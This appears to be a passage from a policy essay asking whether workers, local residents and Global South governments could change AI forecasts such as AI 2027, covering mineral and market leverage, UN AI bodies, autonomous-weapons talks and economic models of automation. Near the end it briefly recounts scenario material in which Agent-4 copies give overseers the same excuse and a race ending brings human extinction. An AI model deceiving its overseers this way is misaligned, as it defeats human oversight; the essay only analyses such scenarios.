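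AI companies don't all want the same thing from politicians, either. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that opposes Leading the Future and supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Campaigners for regulation now have a rich ally in Anthropic, although it is one of the companies they want to regulate.

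## What leverage do Global South governments have?

Governments of poorer countries have little money or attention to spare for a technology that other countries are building. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that these governments should still devote some of both to it. The paper, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, is about AI that does economically valuable work at least as well as people, which is close to what others call AGI. Its definition of the Global South includes more than 130 countries but excludes China and Singapore.

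Abungu and colleagues describe six dangers and link most of them to weaknesses that many Global South countries share. Countries that grew by selling cheap labour, in factories or call centres, could lose the work if AI lets foreign companies do it at home for less. Outside powers already supply drones to fighters in countries where wars keep recurring, and could supply better ones. Weak courts and regulators would do little to stop a ruler who used AI to watch dissidents, or whose AI-run weapons would carry out any order. High trust in technology and lower levels of education could make people easier to manipulate. Models trained mostly on Western text might further marginalise local cultures. An AI with the wrong goals could kill people everywhere.

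The economic argument is the most relevant to leverage, because cheap labour is one of the things these countries can withhold, and it loses value as AI improves. The argument about trust is weaker because it relies on polls that found people in developing countries unusually hopeful about AI, while the Pew surveys described earlier found more worry than excitement there.

Abungu and colleagues argue that national regulation would not be enough, since people could reach a banned AI through a virtual private network and the data centres running it might be abroad. They also write that, to their knowledge, no regulator in the Global South had yet investigated the use of AI. Brazil's data protection authority had come close in July 2024, when it made Meta stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI until the company agreed to explain how people could object. Abungu and colleagues therefore want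 governments to act while the technology is still in development, by appointing expert groups specifically on highly capable AI, covering it in national and regional policy, and forming coalitions to press the leading companies and Western states. But they don't explain what a company would lose by ignoring such a coalition.

*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore could have leverage if they host the computers that train advanced AI, if developers still need human feedback from workers there, or if local programmers can turn freely released models into riskier ones. It also points to diplomacy, which poorer countries have used to change global rules before. In the dispute over patents on medicines, for instance, they insisted that public health came before intellectual property, and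 in 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization largely accepted this. The point about human feedback has held up least well, since companies can move data work to another country or use AI instead.

### What can they withhold?

A country's leverage depends partly on how soon buyers could find a substitute for what it controls. The table leaves out China.

| Source of leverage | Who holds it | Who needs it | How easily buyers can replace it |
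|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals | Congo (cobalt), Chile (copper), Indonesia (nickel) | Makers of batteries, cables and electrical equipment | Slowly, since a new mine can take over ten years, but they can use up stocks or change materials |
| Energy and data centre sites | Gulf monarchies, India, Brazil, Malaysia | AI companies short of power at home | Easily before they build, hardly at all afterwards |
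| Users and markets | India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria | Companies that sell AI services or advertising | India is hard to replace, a small country is not |
| Skilled people | India above all | AI companies and universities in rich countries | With difficulty, but the people decide for themselves where to work |
| Votes | Every state | Anyone who wants a rule to apply worldwide | Fairly easily, by making agreements in smaller groups |

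The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt, which goes mainly into batteries. In February 2025 it stopped all cobalt exports, and in October it replaced the ban with quotas. By the end of the year, one of the world's poorest countries had more than doubled the global price. The restrictions had no visible effect on AI. Data centres need little cobalt, and battery makers can switch to cobalt-free batteries.

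China's controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, had far more effect that year. Some foreign car factories stopped work, and in the autumn the United States cut tariffs and suspended a rule on technology exports as part of a truce. China refines most of the world's rare earths and most of Congo's cobalt. Many other countries have rare earths in the ground, but a country that only mines ore has much less to bargain with.

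The United States is trying to reduce its dependence on China through Pax Silica, a group it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and minerals. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined in June 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Washington plans three initial agreements, worth a modest $1 million to $50 million each, starting with a trial at Panama's ports and customs. Chile is the world's largest producer of copper, which every data centre needs in large quantities, and might have held out for more, but many members were anxious to keep their access to American AI.

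The Gulf monarchies have used their energy to get a better deal. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi, planned to draw 5 gigawatts. That November the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, one Emirati and one Saudi. Aschenbrenner wanted to keep sites like these in America. In return, the Emirates promised to finance American data centres at least as large as their own. Washington can still refuse to sell them the next generation of chips. Most African governments cannot make a similar offer because they have little spare power. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa live without electricity.

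Access to their markets helped Indonesia and Malaysia win quick concessions from Elon Musk's companies in January 2026. People had been using Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to produce sexual images of real women and children. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia a day later. Within the week, Musk's social network X announced new limits on editing pictures of real people, and both countries restored access after the company promised further safeguards. British and Californian authorities were also investigating, so the two blocks were only part of the pressure. The concessions also involved only one feature of one product, which is much easier to change than what a company is trying to build. India could threaten a larger loss because it is one of the biggest markets for chatbots. For now, companies want Indian users enough that OpenAI gave them a free year of a paid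 ChatGPT plan.

Skilled people are probably the South's most valuable contribution to AI and the hardest for its governments to use as leverage. Indians receive about 70 percent of H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire foreign specialists. When President Trump put a $100,000 fee on new applications in September 2025, India's government complained of the harm to families, but the fee went ahead. India could not credibly threaten to keep its engineers at home, because they want to go and a democracy can't easily stop them.

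### Chinese models and American companies

AI companies and their home governments have leverage as well, because they can withhold the models. In mid-2026 the US government held up the release of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, so members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the choice many countries face between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese ones, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

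If a health ministry in Ghana, for example, rents an American model over the internet, the supplier can raise the price, change the model or cut off access. If the ministry downloads a Chinese model instead, nobody in Beijing or San Francisco can switch it off. The ministry can also keep patients' records in the country and train the model further on local languages. Even a government that prefers the American model gains bargaining power, because it can threaten to use a Chinese one instead. Tanner and colleagues report that several firms are already turning to Chinese models, or combining them with American ones, where the American ones are expensive or hard to get.

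But a country that downloads a model still needs chips to run it. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for the rest of the world, including Europe. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, and a downloaded copy falls further behind as newer versions come out. The country then depends on a Chinese company's willingness to publish the next one.

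Acting on that willingness may now require Beijing's permission. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until China finalises the list, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

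Copies that foreigners have already downloaded are therefore safe. For restricted models, though, the draft puts the tightest limits on copies run on a foreign customer's own machines, which give the customer the most control, and the loosest on rented access, which the supplier can cut off. Little would change for Ghana if officials routinely approved open releases, but if they held back the strongest models, countries that had turned to China to stop depending on American companies would depend on a Chinese ministry instead. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable, and China has a reason to keep that promise, because open models have done more than its diplomacy to improve its standing in poorer countries.

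### The New Delhi summit

In the *AI 2027* scenario, India joins other governments in demanding a pause. When India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first in the series held in the Global South, it asked for wider access to AI. It wanted affordable computing, open-source tools, training, and uses for AI in farming, health and schools.

Ninety countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund have endorsed the resulting New Delhi Declaration, according to the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). Both the United States and China signed, which committed them to little. The declaration "takes note" of a charter for spreading AI, a collection of safety tools, a network of scientific institutions and several other projects, and describes nearly all of them as voluntary. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) criticises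 it for lacking enforceable safety standards or any mechanism to deal with lost jobs. The declaration also does not mention the UN's new scientific panel on AI or the global dialogue due that July.

India did better on investment. Companies pledged more than $200 billion, although two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, account for about $210 billion between them and plan to spend it over seven to ten years. Foreign companies pledged smaller sums. The pledges therefore reflect the wealth of Indian business at least as much as the government's leverage over Silicon Valley.

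Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries are on the India AI Impact Summit's list of signatories, which does not include Nigeria, South Africa or Congo. Some of the missing countries may not have sent anyone. Still, the summit promised to speak for the Global South, and much of the South did not sign. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* reports that experts doubted whether the meeting could change the course of international AI governance.

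### A panel and a dialogue at the UN

The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members the following February, the United States demanded a recorded vote and lost 117–2, joined only by Paraguay. The US delegate called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, wanted international frameworks that guaranteed developing countries a fair part in shaping the rules.

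Poorer countries thus got a panel that Washington didn't want, drawn from every region of the world and co-chaired by the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa and the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio. But America's allies in Europe and Asia also voted for the panel, as did Russia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). We can therefore infer little from the vote about what the South could pass against united rich countries. The panel is also limited to assessing evidence. Its first report, in July 2026, made no policy recommendations, because the co-chairs thought these would politicise its work.

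All 193 member states could take part in the first dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. Developing countries asked for computing power, data and skills, and for enough expertise to build and regulate AI as well as use it. That last request echoes the decolonial critics. The co-chairs endorsed it in their summary and called for more investment, but the summary does not oblige anyone to pay. Costa Rica made a more modest proposal, that countries agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways to report incidents. A small developer could then prove its product safe once, instead of separately to each regulator.

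Chatham House says bluntly that the UN process cannot bind the United States or China. Its future is also uncertain. The second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), but the Assembly has not yet authorised a third.

Rich countries have some reason to want poorer ones involved in AI rules. The campaign group Encode Justice (2025) argues that companies could exploit gaps in any rules that left the South out. The argument holds for scams or unsafe chatbots, which a company can run from almost anywhere. It is weaker for training the most advanced AI, because companies could only do that in a country with an enormous data centre.

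### Autonomous weapons

Southern governments had a more definite aim in the talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Brazil, Mexico and Panama joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand in seeking a legally binding protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The seven wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft by the end of 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years. Egypt wanted a fixed deadline.

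Global South governments had a large majority on their side. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to move to negotiations, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Nine countries abstained and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, and the United States and Russia are the world's two largest nuclear powers.

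After talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, the members agreed to spend 2027 and 2028 working out "an international instrument". The text uses "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The members put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding. Campaigners called the mandate "watered-down", while the Swiss president of the conference considered it a significant step after more than ten years of discussion.

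Brazil and its partners gained a deadline and a drafting process, but not the treaty commitment they most wanted. Support for a treaty was also narrower than the October vote suggests. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a count by the coalition Stop Killer Robots in which 98 states supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. India, which has a large army and hostile neighbours, voted against the first General Assembly resolution on these weapons in 2023.

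If the talks fail, the majority could write a treaty elsewhere. Campaigners and middle-sized states did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, after the need for consensus had stalled progress in the same convention. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty, but the landmine ban made the weapon disreputable for many years, and the United States largely stopped using it. Software would be harder to stigmatise, since an inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether a person or a program chooses its targets.

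### Which governments, and on whose behalf?

India, Brazil and the Gulf monarchies can each bargain with an AI company on their own. India has users, engineers and large domestic companies. The Gulf monarchies have money and energy. Brazil has a big market, plenty of renewable power, and diplomats who are good at assembling coalitions. A country like Chad or Malawi has a vote in international bodies, perhaps some minerals, and few officials to send to negotiations in Geneva.

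Some smaller countries hope to gain influence by pooling their resources. Brazil's AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African initiative is building AI computing centres that charge in local currencies and develop models in African languages. These projects would make their members less dependent on foreign suppliers, which is useful even if it gives them no influence over companies in California. But the larger Southern states also compete with each other for data centres. India and Brazil, for example, each have an incentive to offer lower taxes or cheaper electricity than the other.

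The rivalry between the United States and China also gives poorer governments bargaining power, as long as both sides want them as partners. Besides Pax Silica, they can join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. By July 2026, 29 countries had signed up, but few were African. Participants in a meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the organisation offered appearances more than clear commitments.

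A government that gains from its leverage may not share the benefits with people in the country. Congo's export ban raised the price of cobalt but left people who dig the metal by hand with fewer buyers. About nine in ten residents of the Emirates are foreigners with no vote on what the Abu Dhabi campus is for. Governments that get cheaper AI may use it against their opponents. Abungu and colleagues cite reports that Uganda and Zimbabwe already use AI to monitor journalists and activists. DFRLab found that civil society and workers' organisations were poorly represented in New Delhi.

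The written consultations before the Geneva dialogue drew more than 1,500 submissions from around the world. Governments were the only group to rank building their countries' capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety highest.

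## Would including these actors change the predictions or only the cast?

Residents have stopped data centres, employees have got a monitoring programme changed, and governments have extracted promises from AI companies. A forecaster can accept all of this and still leave these groups out. If someone added a dockers' union and the government of Brazil to *AI 2027*, but every important event still happened on the same date and in the same way, the extra characters would not have changed its predictions.

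To tell whether a new actor matters, one first has to list what a scenario predicts. Five quantities cover most of it. (This list, like the four roles, is only a reading aid.)

| Quantity | What it covers | In *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How fast AI improves | A year's worth of algorithmic progress every week by September 2027 |
| Intensity of the race | How close the rivals are, and what they will risk to stay ahead | DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain |
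| Chance of a slowdown | How likely those in charge are to stop or wait | A ten-member committee decides, 6–4 |
| Control | Whose orders the AIs follow | A committee's in one ending, nobody's in the other |
| Gains and losses | Who ends up richer, poorer or dead | Basic income in one ending, extinction in the other |

Including an actor changes the dynamics only if it changes at least one of these five quantities. This test is stricter than the one for agency. If a march forces a minister to resign and the successor follows the same policy, the marchers have agency because they changed the next event, but they haven't changed any of the five quantities.

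The quantities can also change independently. Higher pay for Kenyan data workers would slightly change who gains from AI without affecting how fast it develops. Two people who disagree about whether workers "matter" to a scenario may be thinking of different quantities.

### Too fast for a strike

One argument that including these actors would change only the cast is that they would have very little time to react once OpenBrain was making a year's worth of algorithmic progress (better methods for building AI, as opposed to more chips) every week. A strike as long as the Hollywood writers' 148 days would last through about 21 years' worth of this progress if the company could keep up that pace, though *AI 2027* expects it to reach the limits of Agent-4's design fairly soon. By the time the union won, its demands would be about obsolete technology.

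Congress and the courts are too slow for the same reason, so opponents would have to act before the acceleration began or persuade the President.

The other half of the case is that AGI could remove workers' leverage. Workers can make demands because employers need them, and AGI would by definition be able to do most of their work. If employers stop needing people, adding unions to a scenario would not change what happens in it.

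### Why nobody would miss us

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) puts this argument in mathematical form. Restrepo is a Yale economist who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. The model's premises are that computers can do every kind of valuable work if they have enough compute, and that compute keeps growing without limit.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, feeding people and delivering goods. Supplementary work might include hospitality, literature and even academic economics. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people doing any of it would hold back the rest of the economy. Some supplementary work may remain with humans.

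Until then, people and machines need each other, and output behaves like a product: if either factor falls to zero, so does the total. Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, output behaves like a sum. Leaving out any work that stays with humans, the formula is:

output = A × (compute + human labour measured in compute)

A is the output that one more unit of compute yields. Each worker counts as the amount of compute needed to do the same work.

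The change from a product to a sum would take away the power of a general strike. Restrepo concludes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". In a simple version of the older economy, where labour earns 60 percent of all income, output falls by about a third if half the workers stop and to zero if they all stop. In the newer economy, if labour's share has shrunk to 1 percent, output falls by half a percent when half the workers stop.

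In this model, workers' total wages are at least as high as before AGI. Workers could in principle move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so employers in a competitive economy have to pay them at least that much. This reasoning is weaker if the zone needs land or energy that the AI economy also uses. Labour's share of income still approaches zero, because almost all the growth goes to the owners of compute. Workers could therefore lose bargaining power even if their total wages rise.

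In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the predictions "striking" and point out that they describe a world with abundant compute as well as AGI. Abundant compute might take a while. Citing a 2023 estimate, Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ calculations a second, and puts a human brain's at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have between 8,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all those computers. In the model, labour's share of income can't exceed the human share of the combined capacity of brains and computers. That ceiling falls to one half only when computers match brains, which would take about 13 to 23 years from 2023 if computing capacity doubled annually.

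This calculation is very rough, because an AI might need far less compute than a brain to do the same job, and labour's share could fall well below its ceiling. But it shows that workers' leverage need not end when AGI arrives. In what Restrepo calls a compute-binding transition, employers know how to automate a job before they have enough compute to make it worthwhile, and workers keep the job in the meantime.

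### What happens to citizens nobody needs?

Restrepo's model has no governments or unions, but *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, considers what might happen to politics in such an economy. Its name comes from the "resource curse" of some oil-rich countries, where a government funded by oil revenue needs its citizens' taxes less and so has less reason to educate them or listen to them. Drago and Laine fear that AI could have the same effect everywhere. *AI 2027* refers readers to the series in its account of 2029, when AI companies are about to become the source of almost all government revenue.

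Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and its citizens still control what happens to the money. But Norwegian companies and public services still need Norwegian workers, and they might not need them in an economy run by AI.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument to culture and the state. In this account, people could lose control of the future without any AI seizing power. Companies replace workers with AI, AI-generated material crowds out human culture, and governments come to depend on AI for revenue, administration and security. Institutions have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work, taxes and consent. As that need disappears, they slowly stop doing so, and an AI-assisted security apparatus can deal with any revolt.

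The declining usefulness of workers and citizens drives this scenario, but nothing they do changes its direction.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, considers such passivity implausible. Jedlička points out that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. For example, a company that replaces its staff gains an advantage, so its competitors do the same. Kulveit and colleagues leave out feedback that would reduce the problem, such as dismissed workers electing a government that taxes or restricts automation. Jedlička thinks highly skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than the workers earlier machines replaced.

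Some workers might support AI development. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs or businesses depend on AI, opposing a movement of people AI has harmed. Electricians who build data centres could easily be AI-loyalists. A scenario that includes workers might therefore end in faster AI development, or in a conflict that nobody wins.

Jedlička's historical evidence is mixed. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, did not stop mechanisation, and the government sent thousands of soldiers against them. The farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s had more success. According to the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the machines did not return on the old scale. But the labourers only delayed one machine in one country and did not redirect the Industrial Revolution. Jedlička does not estimate how likely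 resistance is to alter the development of AI, and admits that current protests are too small to halt its spread.

### From exploitation to exclusion

The arguments so far concern people whom employers currently need. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026), Lechuga López and Lara consider people in the Global South who could lose their place in the economy before a machine can do their work.

Lechuga López and Lara call someone "economically invisible" if the systems that allocate credit, insurance, contracts and public programmes can't reliably observe that person's identity, transactions, work or risk. The opposite is a "machine-legible" person, who has a stable identity, standard records and output that a computer can measure and compare. They hypothesise that as AI takes over these decisions, it will favour people it can check, and many informal workers and small producers will lose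 access to the economy without anyone replacing them.

A farmer in Malawi who sells maize for cash may get a loan for seed from a local trader who has known her for years. If an AI system in another country takes over the lending, it may find no payment history and refuse her. She then plants less, sells less and has even fewer records to show the next lender, even though AI has not replaced her and her work is as useful as before. On this view, an accountant with a long digital record may lose a job to AI sooner than the farmer does, because the accountant's work is already in a form that software can handle.

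Lechuga López and Lara describe three possible futures. In the first, location stops mattering, and somebody in a remote village gets the same diagnosis, teaching and advice as somebody in a rich city. In the second, the rich no longer need large human populations. AI does the work, power gathers in a few places, and poor countries matter only for their land and minerals, which outsiders exploit with little local help. The third, which they consider the most plausible, lies between these two and resembles the present, but with greater inequality. Informal economies survive but lose contact with AI-run finance, trade and government.

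In the second future, people go from being exploited to being excluded. Colonial rulers needed people to dig, harvest and carry, so those people could sometimes resist by refusing. An owner of AI and robots might not need people for anything, so those who are excluded may have nothing to withhold. Exclusion would affect individuals and classes more than whole countries, since rich people in Lagos or São Paulo would probably escape it.

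If the hypothesis is right, it suggests that including these actors would not change the predictions about speed and control, because excluded people have little influence over either. But it also predicts a loss that *AI 2027* does not mention, at least for the years before foreign aid and basic income end poverty.

The paper shows that many people live in countries with low incomes and corrupt institutions, but it doesn't follow any group of borrowers or farmers to see whether AI excluded them. Some digital systems have had the opposite effect. Kenyan lenders, for example, have used mobile money records to offer small loans to people who had never had a bank account, though often at high interest rates. A good test would compare what happened to people with and without formal records after a lender or insurer adopted AI.

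Exclusion would also be less complete than the second future suggests if governments could still restrict exports, as Congo did with cobalt. But those governments might not share the proceeds with people they no longer needed.

### The slow-adoption argument

The opposing case begins with the claim that human and organisational change will set the pace at which AI transforms society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make this claim in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, though they expect AI itself to keep improving quickly. They list regulation, professional norms, organisational inertia and "political pushback" among the things that slow AI down. If they are right, the people who adopt, regulate or refuse AI help determine when it transforms society, and a scenario that leaves them out is likely to get its dates wrong.

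Medicine is their main example. AI may discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and the rules that deal with them. *AI 2027* partly accepts this. In its scenario, even with superintelligence advising the government, new drugs pass through the American regulator at "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow) speed".

Another reason for delay is that a tool can do well in tests and then fail in use. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for detecting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. They argue that where mistakes are dangerous, the methods in use are often decades behind the latest research. Current AI is far better than that tool, but hospitals still have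 reason to check a system before trusting it, and nurses or patients who have seen one fail may resist the next.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) conclude more generally that a long chain of events separates an improvement in AI from its effects on society, and that people have "many points of leverage" along it. They think this would still hold if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on what it can do lie outside the technology.

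This argument has a weakness, at least as a reply to *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain uses its best systems inside the company and doesn't need to sell them first. It can automate AI research without waiting for hospitals to write procurement rules or schools to retrain teachers. Slow adoption elsewhere would then delay job losses and new medicines but do little to delay superintelligence. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, similarly accepts that labour markets may change slowly but doesn't regard that as the main question.

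Kapoor and colleagues answer that AI research may itself be harder to automate than forecasters expect. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote about AI research. Such results go out of date quickly, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

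Slow adoption would be a bigger obstacle later in the story, when OpenBrain needs land and workers for robot factories. The special economic zones remove that obstacle only because governments agree to waive the usual rules.

Forecasters are worse at predicting what people will do than what technology will do, which is another reason to take outsiders seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the technological predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, as "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. The *AI 2027* team's mistake about public concern fits this pattern.

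That record doesn't show that critics would predict better. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that no one knows what AI's social effects will be three to five years ahead. Adding voters and unions might therefore widen the range of plausible dates for AGI without changing the most likely one. That would still change the prediction, and it would matter to a government planning for 2030, which needs to know whether a forecast could be off by a few months or by ten years.

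Forecasts can also provoke the reactions they leave out. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people expecting superintelligence, whether or not it arrives. This would be like a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its customers believe it will. If millions of office workers believed they would lose their jobs within two years, they might strike or vote for a ban while employers still needed them.

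### Bargaining before the deadline

The two cases are compatible if outsiders have leverage now and lose it later. In Restrepo's model, people with an essential skill that machines don't yet have can earn a large premium, which disappears when AI learns the last of their tasks. Their position is strongest just before they become replaceable. In the version where better algorithms arrive suddenly, wages also drop suddenly, so these people may have little warning.

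OpenBrain's staff reach this point in June 2027. Its best human researchers know that these are the last few months in which their labour will matter, and they respond by working longer hours. They could instead have demanded a safety review or an outside seat on the board. (In the scenario, the safety researchers don't find clear signs of trouble until September.)

Workers need the gains they win before automation to last after it. Jedlička stresses that early choices about a technology can be hard to reverse. For example, Britain set a standard track width for new railways in 1846, after rival companies had built incompatible lines, and its trains still use that width. A legal right to vote on AI policy or a public share in AI companies might last in the same way. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing the income from it.

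Kulveit and colleagues would doubt that such arrangements could survive. A railway gauge lasts because changing it would be expensive for everybody, but whoever has to pay for a citizen's dividend would be a powerful opponent of it, and nobody could strike to defend it. Pensions offer some hope, since governments pay them to people who no longer work, largely because those people vote. That protection lasts only while elections decide who governs, and Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to become a formality.

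### First illustration: fewer data centres

The arithmetic below uses figures from *AI 2027* to illustrate how much the timing matters, but it is not a forecast.

According to *AI 2027*, about half of past AI progress came from better algorithms and half from more compute. Call the normal rate of each 1, and let the pace of AI progress be half of one plus half of the other:

pace = ½ × algorithmic rate + ½ × compute growth

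Suppose that opposition to data centres halves compute growth, from 1 to 0.5. In early 2026, OpenBrain's AIs raise its algorithmic rate to 1.5, so the company does in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. By September 2027 the rate is 50. The last two rows of the table show the case where a shortage of compute also slows the algorithmic work.

| Stage and assumption | Algorithmic rate with opposition | Pace without opposition | Pace with opposition | Fall |
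|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026, algorithms unaffected | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 20% |
| September 2027, algorithms unaffected | 50 | 25.5 | 25.25 | 1% |
| September 2027, algorithmic rate falls by a fifth | 40 | 25.5 | 20.25 | 21% |
| September 2027, algorithmic rate halves | 25 | 25.5 | 12.75 | 50% |

The first two rows support the argument that events move too fast for outsiders to have much influence. A campaign that slows AI progress by a fifth in 2026 slows it by only 1 percent in 2027, because by then nearly all the progress comes from algorithms.

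The other rows matter because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed in September 2027, but they speed up algorithmic progress "only" fiftyfold because there isn't enough compute for experiments. If halving compute growth eventually halved the number of useful experiments, and the rate of algorithmic progress with it, the overall pace would also halve. The slowdown could be anywhere from 1 to 50 percent, depending on how well AIs can make progress without experiments.

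Opponents would need to start early, because slowing growth doesn't remove the chips companies already have. If compute normally doubles every year and opposition makes it double every two years instead, it would still take two years before companies had half the compute they would otherwise have had. To leave Agent-4's experiments short of compute in September 2027, the campaign would have had to slow growth this much from September 2025. Actual ballot measures and bans have held back much less than half of the industry's growth.

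The formula is crude. At an algorithmic rate of 4, it gives a pace of 2.5, while *AI 2027* gives roughly 2. The formula also leaves out China. If only Americans blocked data centres, OpenBrain would slow down but DeepCent would not, so the race would be closer. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its lead while it rebuilds its AI to be safer, then regains it because it has five times DeepCent's compute. If campaigners reduced that advantage, the committee might be less willing to risk a slowdown.

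Over a longer period, Restrepo's model gives data centre opponents much more influence. Once AI does all the scientific work, economic growth depends on compute:

output growth = compute growth × (1 + 1/β)

β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β stays the same, halving compute growth halves economic growth. In that economy, a country that could refuse land or electricity for data centres would have leverage long after its workers had lost theirs. Restrepo also finds that this economy grows steadily, without the explosive growth found in many AGI scenarios, so the two sets of figures describe rather different futures.

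### Second illustration: three more votes

A committee's vote separates the two endings of *AI 2027*. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. If three outside members had joined and voted no, and the other ten votes had stayed the same, the proposal would have lost 6–7. Two outside members voting no would have produced a tie.

Within the scenario, those three votes could matter more than anything else outsiders do, because the race ending leads to human extinction. The votes would directly change the chance of a slowdown, and therefore also affect control and everyone's gains and losses. This would not require anyone to block a data centre or organise a strike, and the speed of AI progress up to that point could be the same.

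The result assumes that the outsiders all vote the same way. Suppose each of the three independently has an 80 percent chance of voting no. The chance that all three do is 0.8³, or about 51 percent, so the proposal would still pass almost half the time. With five outsiders, at least four would have to vote no to block it, which has about a 74 percent chance of happening. A union official who had heard that DeepCent was two months behind might well support continuing, as might a representative of a poor country whose government hoped for cheap medicine.

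The outsiders also wouldn't get their seats automatically. Even when the committee grows in the slowdown ending, the new seats go to more executives and officials. Outsiders would need some leverage before the crucial meeting, perhaps a threat from Congress or from OpenBrain's staff in October 2027. So anyone using this example still has to explain why those in charge would share the decision.

Outsiders could also affect the decision without having a vote. In the slowdown ending, outside safety researchers do this partly by reducing "groupthink". A former union negotiator, for instance, might notice that Agent-4's isolated copies were all using the same excuse, though interpretability experts are better qualified to spot this.

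### Which outcomes are worth predicting?

Both illustrations use the quantities that *AI 2027* already tracks. A third position is that including more people would change which quantities a forecast tracks. Its supporters could agree that a farmers' movement won't affect the date of superintelligence and still object to building the whole forecast around that date.

*How AI Fails Us*, by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, criticises the vision of autonomous systems that outperform people in more and more fields. The paper argues that this vision treats intelligence as something a machine has by itself, when much of it is social. It also argues that the vision leads developers to measure how well AI replaces people instead of how much it helps them work together, and that it concentrates decisions in an engineering elite. The paper points to an older tradition of building computers to support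 human creativity and cooperation.

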